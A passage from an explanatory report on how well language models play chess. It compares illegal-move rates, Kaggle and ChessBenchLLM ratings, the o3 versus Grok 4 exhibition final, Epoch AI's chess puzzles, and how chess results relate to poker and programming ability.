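| GPT-6 Astra, high | 99.5% | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 98.2% | 11 |
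| Claude Opus 4.6, no reasoning | 93.4% | 9 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 93.1% | 20 |
| Kimi K2.5, no reasoning | 80.4% | 11 |

In a game of 40 moves, a model at Kimi K2's level would make about seven illegal first attempts. GPT-6 Astra would make one illegal first attempt every five games. Even if GPT-6 Astra never recovered from an illegal move, it would finish about 82% of such games without forfeiting.

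o3 had almost reached this level by the time of the exhibition, so the main change is that many other models have caught up with it. Models that answer without reasoning have improved much less. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, half a year after Kimi K2, and without reasoning it still gets about one move in five wrong at the first attempt.

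## How strong the players were and what the result says about reasoning

While commentating on the final, Magnus Carlsen guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1200 and Grok 4 at about 800. TechRadar described 800 as slightly above a beginner and 1200 as the level of an ordinary hobby player. Kaggle's own estimates, which Chessdom published after the event, were also on a human scale but higher, at 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4.

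Carlsen's estimates and Kaggle's ratings both put o3 well ahead of Grok, but Kaggle's figures are 486 points higher for o3 and 595 points higher for Grok. Carlsen was judging a few games in which he saw the models lose their queens, and he was also entertaining an audience. Kaggle's ranking is the better guide to the order of the models because it draws on far more games. It is less certain how well its ratings predict results against people, because no people played in those games.

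### How Kaggle made its ranking

Google had announced more than a hundred games between every pair of models, but Kaggle later wrote of "40+ matches per pairing". The smaller number is probably right, because Kaggle gave it after the games were over, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used exactly 40 games per pair for their 2026 ranking, with each model playing White in 20. With eight models, 40 games per pair makes 1,120 games in all and 280 for each model, compared with the twelve that o3 played in the exhibition.

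Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues turn results into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each player a number and predicts the score between any two players from the gap between their numbers, using the same formula as Elo ratings. A computer adjusts all the numbers until the predictions best fit the results. Grok's games against Gemini and Gemini's games against o3 therefore also help determine the gap between Grok and o3. A knockout provides few of these indirect comparisons, and a language model that meets a strong opponent early may play only four games.

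The game results determine only the differences between the models' ratings, so the researchers set the lowest-rated model to 0. To convert the ratings to a more familiar scale, they have the models play Stockfish at several reduced skill levels that have approximate engine ratings, and see where each model falls among them. They warn that this is less reliable for models outside the range of those levels.

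Kaggle probably made the estimates of August 2025 in a similar way. If so, "human rating" is a loose term for a number that comes from games against a weakened engine. According to the method page of ChessBenchLLM, language models would do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses. Acher's four-move sequence that led GPT-5 into an illegal move exploits one such weakness. Adjusting Kaggle's figures for this would bring them closer to Carlsen's.

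### What a 4-0 win adds

If no games are drawn, a player has a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four games against an equally strong opponent. Kaggle rated o3 291 points above its opponent in the final, which gives o3 an expected score of about 0.84 per game and about a 50% chance (0.84⁴) of winning 4-0.

The other estimates of the gap give somewhat different odds. The 2026 rows come from Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, who still included both finalists.

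| Estimate | o3 | Grok 4 | Gap | o3's expected score per game | Chance of 4-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsen's guess | 1200 | 800 | 400 | 0.91 | 68% |
| Kaggle, August 2025 | 1686 | 1395 | 291 | 0.84 | 50% |
| Kaggle, 2026, normal start | 1009 | 773 | 236 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Kaggle, 2026, set openings | 934 | 739 | 195 | 0.75 | 32% |

The last column assumes that no game is drawn. If one game in ten were drawn and the expected score stayed at 0.84, o3 would win 79% of its games and sweep the match only 39% of the time. The calculation also treats the games as independent, although the models nearly always opened with the Sicilian and may have repeated the same mistakes. Repeated mistakes would make sweeps more common, and a sweep would therefore be weaker evidence. The August 2025 ratings had also already been converted to a human scale, which may have stretched or shrunk the gap.

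With these reservations, a 4-0 result is about eight times as likely with a gap of 291 points as between equal players. The result is fair evidence that o3 was stronger, but very weak evidence of how much stronger, since a gap of 400 points would make a 4-0 result only slightly more likely than a gap of 291 would.

A 40-game match would be far more informative. At an average of 0.84 points per game, o3 would score 33 or 34 points. If the two players were equally strong, a given player would score at least 33 in about one of every 47,000 such matches.

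Google took the exhibition games from a larger set of matches, so Kaggle may already have counted them in its ranking. If so, the 4-0 final adds no evidence beyond the ratings of 1686 and 1395. If Kaggle had picked four other games between the finalists, Grok would have had about an even chance of not losing all four.

### Ratings in 2026

In February 2026, Kelly reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had taken the lead in Kaggle's chess ranking. In September, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published the full figures for eleven models available in February. Gemini 3 Pro had 1325 points, with a 95% range of 1217 to 1428, and Flash had 1297 (1205 to 1405), so either could be stronger. o3 was third with 1009 (928 to 1107), ahead of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 with 933, though their ranges overlap. Grok 4 was fifth with 773 (701 to 868).

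o3 did not get worse between 1686 and 1009. The 2026 scale starts from DeepSeek V3.2, the weakest model in that group, at 0. The August scale was an estimate of human strength. A rating only has meaning among the players and under the rules that produced it.

ChessBenchLLM covers newer models. It appears to be the project of one person, who isn't named on the website but writes as "I" on the method page. The ratings use Glicko-2, a system similar to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. To relate the ratings to human play, the operator includes engines with fixed ratings on the scale that the chess site Lichess uses for slow games. A program that moves at random has a fixed rating of 400, the lowest Lichess allows, but models can be rated lower, even below zero.

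The following ratings are from ChessBenchLLM's table of November 2026.

| Player | Released | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | February 2026 | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |
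| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
| Maia-1100 | – | 1628 | fixed | 537 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | April 2026 | 501 | 359 to 643 | 55 |
| Random mover | – | 400 | fixed | 2,003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 345 | 223 to 468 | 48 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | −138 | −227 to −50 | 289 |

Thirteen games are enough to show that Gemini 4 Carbon is much better than o3, but too few to show whether it is better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the listed ratings, o3 would score about one point per 188 games against Gemini 4 Carbon on average. Even if o3's true rating is at the top of its range and Gemini 4 Carbon's is at the bottom, Gemini 4 Carbon would score 93%. The site converts Gemini 4 Carbon's rating to about 2132 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, though it calls such conversions rough. That is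 the level of a strong club player and far below any serious engine.

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished third in the exhibition but has a lower rating than the random mover on ChessBenchLLM. The random mover never makes an illegal move, while a model on ChessBenchLLM forfeits after two illegal attempts at the same move, instead of Kaggle's four. ChessBenchLLM's harness is more generous in other ways, since it also gives the model a text diagram of the board and shows it its earlier reasoning. The ratings therefore depend on both the model and its harness, and a gap of several hundred points can come partly from the rules on retries.

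Ratings from different lists can't be compared directly, but Liu and colleagues' ranking and ChessBenchLLM both include o3 and the chess program Maia-1100. o3 was below Maia-1100 on both, although it was the best language model in Liu and colleagues' ranking. Maia-1100 is named after the rating of the human amateurs it imitates, and its own rating is higher, so ranking below it doesn't mean o3 is rated below 1100. These results do make Kaggle's rating of 1686 for o3 look rather high.

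### Positions that no model had seen

Memory of published games could still account for part of these ratings, because every game begins from a known position. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues started games from 20 different openings and found almost the same order, with only the two Gemini models changing places. But those openings were popular, so the result mainly shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the Sicilian. Their analysis with Stockfish is better evidence on this question. On average, the models were about level early in the game and drew apart in the middlegame, where a memorised line is less likely to help.

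Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) deals with memory more directly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, generated 100 new positions with a program:

1. The program plays the first six moves of a game at random for both sides.
2. Stockfish, weakened to a randomly chosen rating, plays the rest.
3. Stockfish at full strength looks for positions where there was a single best move and the player missed it.
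4. The program discards positions in which the best move simply takes an undefended piece, or a more valuable piece with a less valuable one.

About five games yield one usable position. A model receives the position as a line of FEN notation and has to give the best move. It can write up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) before it answers. It gets no credit for a good second choice.

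Epoch AI also gave 20 of the puzzles to each of five human players. The players' ratings are from the US Chess Federation, except for player E's, which is from Chess.com.

| Player | Rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2400 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
| B | 2035 | 75% | not reported |
| C | 2265 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
| D | 1700 | 47% | 6.5 minutes |
| E | 2000 | 40% | 6.8 minutes |

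When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, the best leading model solved less than 40%. By late November 2026, the highest score was 79%, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Epoch AI's page of results for that model and its rivals.

The comparison with people needs a small correction because their puzzles were harder than average. Models scored 5.4 percentage points lower on those puzzles than on the full set. If the best model's score fell by the same amount, it would be about 74%, level with the two best players. But with only 20 puzzles, a player who solves 15 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere between 53% and 89%.

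When the test was new, no model could have memorised the answers, because the positions had not existed before. Models may still recognise familiar patterns such as forks and pins, but human players do that too. The rise from under 40% to 79% is therefore good evidence that models have become better at working out moves, and simple recall can't explain it.

Solving puzzles is still different from playing well. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 51% of the puzzles, while an OpenAI model released on 11 December 2025, evidently GPT-5.2, solved 60%. Yet with both models at the high reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 is more than 1,100 points behind Gemini on ChessBenchLLM. Each puzzle requires only one move, so a mistake affects only that puzzle, but one bad move can lose a game even after forty good ones.

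### What observers concluded from the play

Pinhata blamed the illegal moves on the models' trouble seeing the board and understanding how the pieces interact. The second problem seems more lasting, since DeepSeek R1 chose illegal moves even though it could name the piece on any square. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues often saw models in check propose a move that left the king under attack, which is a failure to connect one piece with another.

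McShane called the quality of play "woeful" but also "a huge step forward compared with a couple of years ago". Both descriptions fit chatbots. On ChessBenchLLM, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from November 2022, is rated −500, and its first attempt at a move was legal less than half the time. GPT-4, from March 2023, is rated 6, and o3 is rated 1334.

GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is an exception to this progression. It dates from 2023 and doesn't reason before answering, yet it is rated 309 points above o3. The two ranges overlap slightly, but a difference this large would be unusual if the models were equally strong.

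Willison (2024), in a post on his blog, *21st November 2024*, relays an explanation from another blogger, Dynomight. The Instruct model is a completion model, which continues a text, so when given the record of a game, it continues with the next move. Presenting the same task as a conversation makes the results much worse. On this theory, many chatbots have more chess ability than their play shows.

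GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is much worse than o3 at hard mathematics. A model can be good at chess because it has learned the patterns of game records, without being good at much else. Models that are more capable in general can also be weaker at chess. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a year after o3, is more than 800 points below it on ChessBenchLLM, even at its extra-high reasoning setting.

This casts some doubt on Google's claim that games give a robust signal of general problem-solving, and the later Game Arena results add to that doubt. In poker, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had ten models play about 180,000 hands each and measured how many big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) they won per 100 hands.

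| Model | Chess rating | Poker, big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15 |
| o3 | 1009 | +30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +47 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +18 |

The best chess model lost money at poker, while one of the worst made money. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between chess and poker is only 0.16, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Between chess and Werewolf, it is 0.62 across eight models. Chess strength therefore seems to go with skill in some games but not in others, although both samples are small. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues similarly conclude that model strength is "not consistent across games".

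Kelly also cited as evidence the models' written thoughts, which discuss pawn structure and king safety. Chess books often discuss these topics, so a model can write about them fluently without using them to choose a move. Scores on new positions are better evidence of planning. Epoch AI thinks its puzzles plausibly measure planning and spatial reasoning, but it rates the broader significance of chess as low.

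After the final, TechRadar asked what Grok might do in a legal document or a travel booking if it throws away a queen in chess. Grok's later success at poker suggests that poor chess doesn't carry over to everything. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3.1 Pro and an Anthropic model released on 5 February 2026, evidently Claude Opus 4.6, the same score on its overall index of ability. Claude solved only 21% of the chess puzzles, against Gemini's 51%, but did better on two programming tests. It scored 79% to Gemini's 76% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing faults in real software, and 33% to 9% on MirrorCode. A company that chose between them by chess results would have picked the weaker programming assistant. Judging whether a model can be trusted with contracts or bookings likewise requires tests of those tasks.
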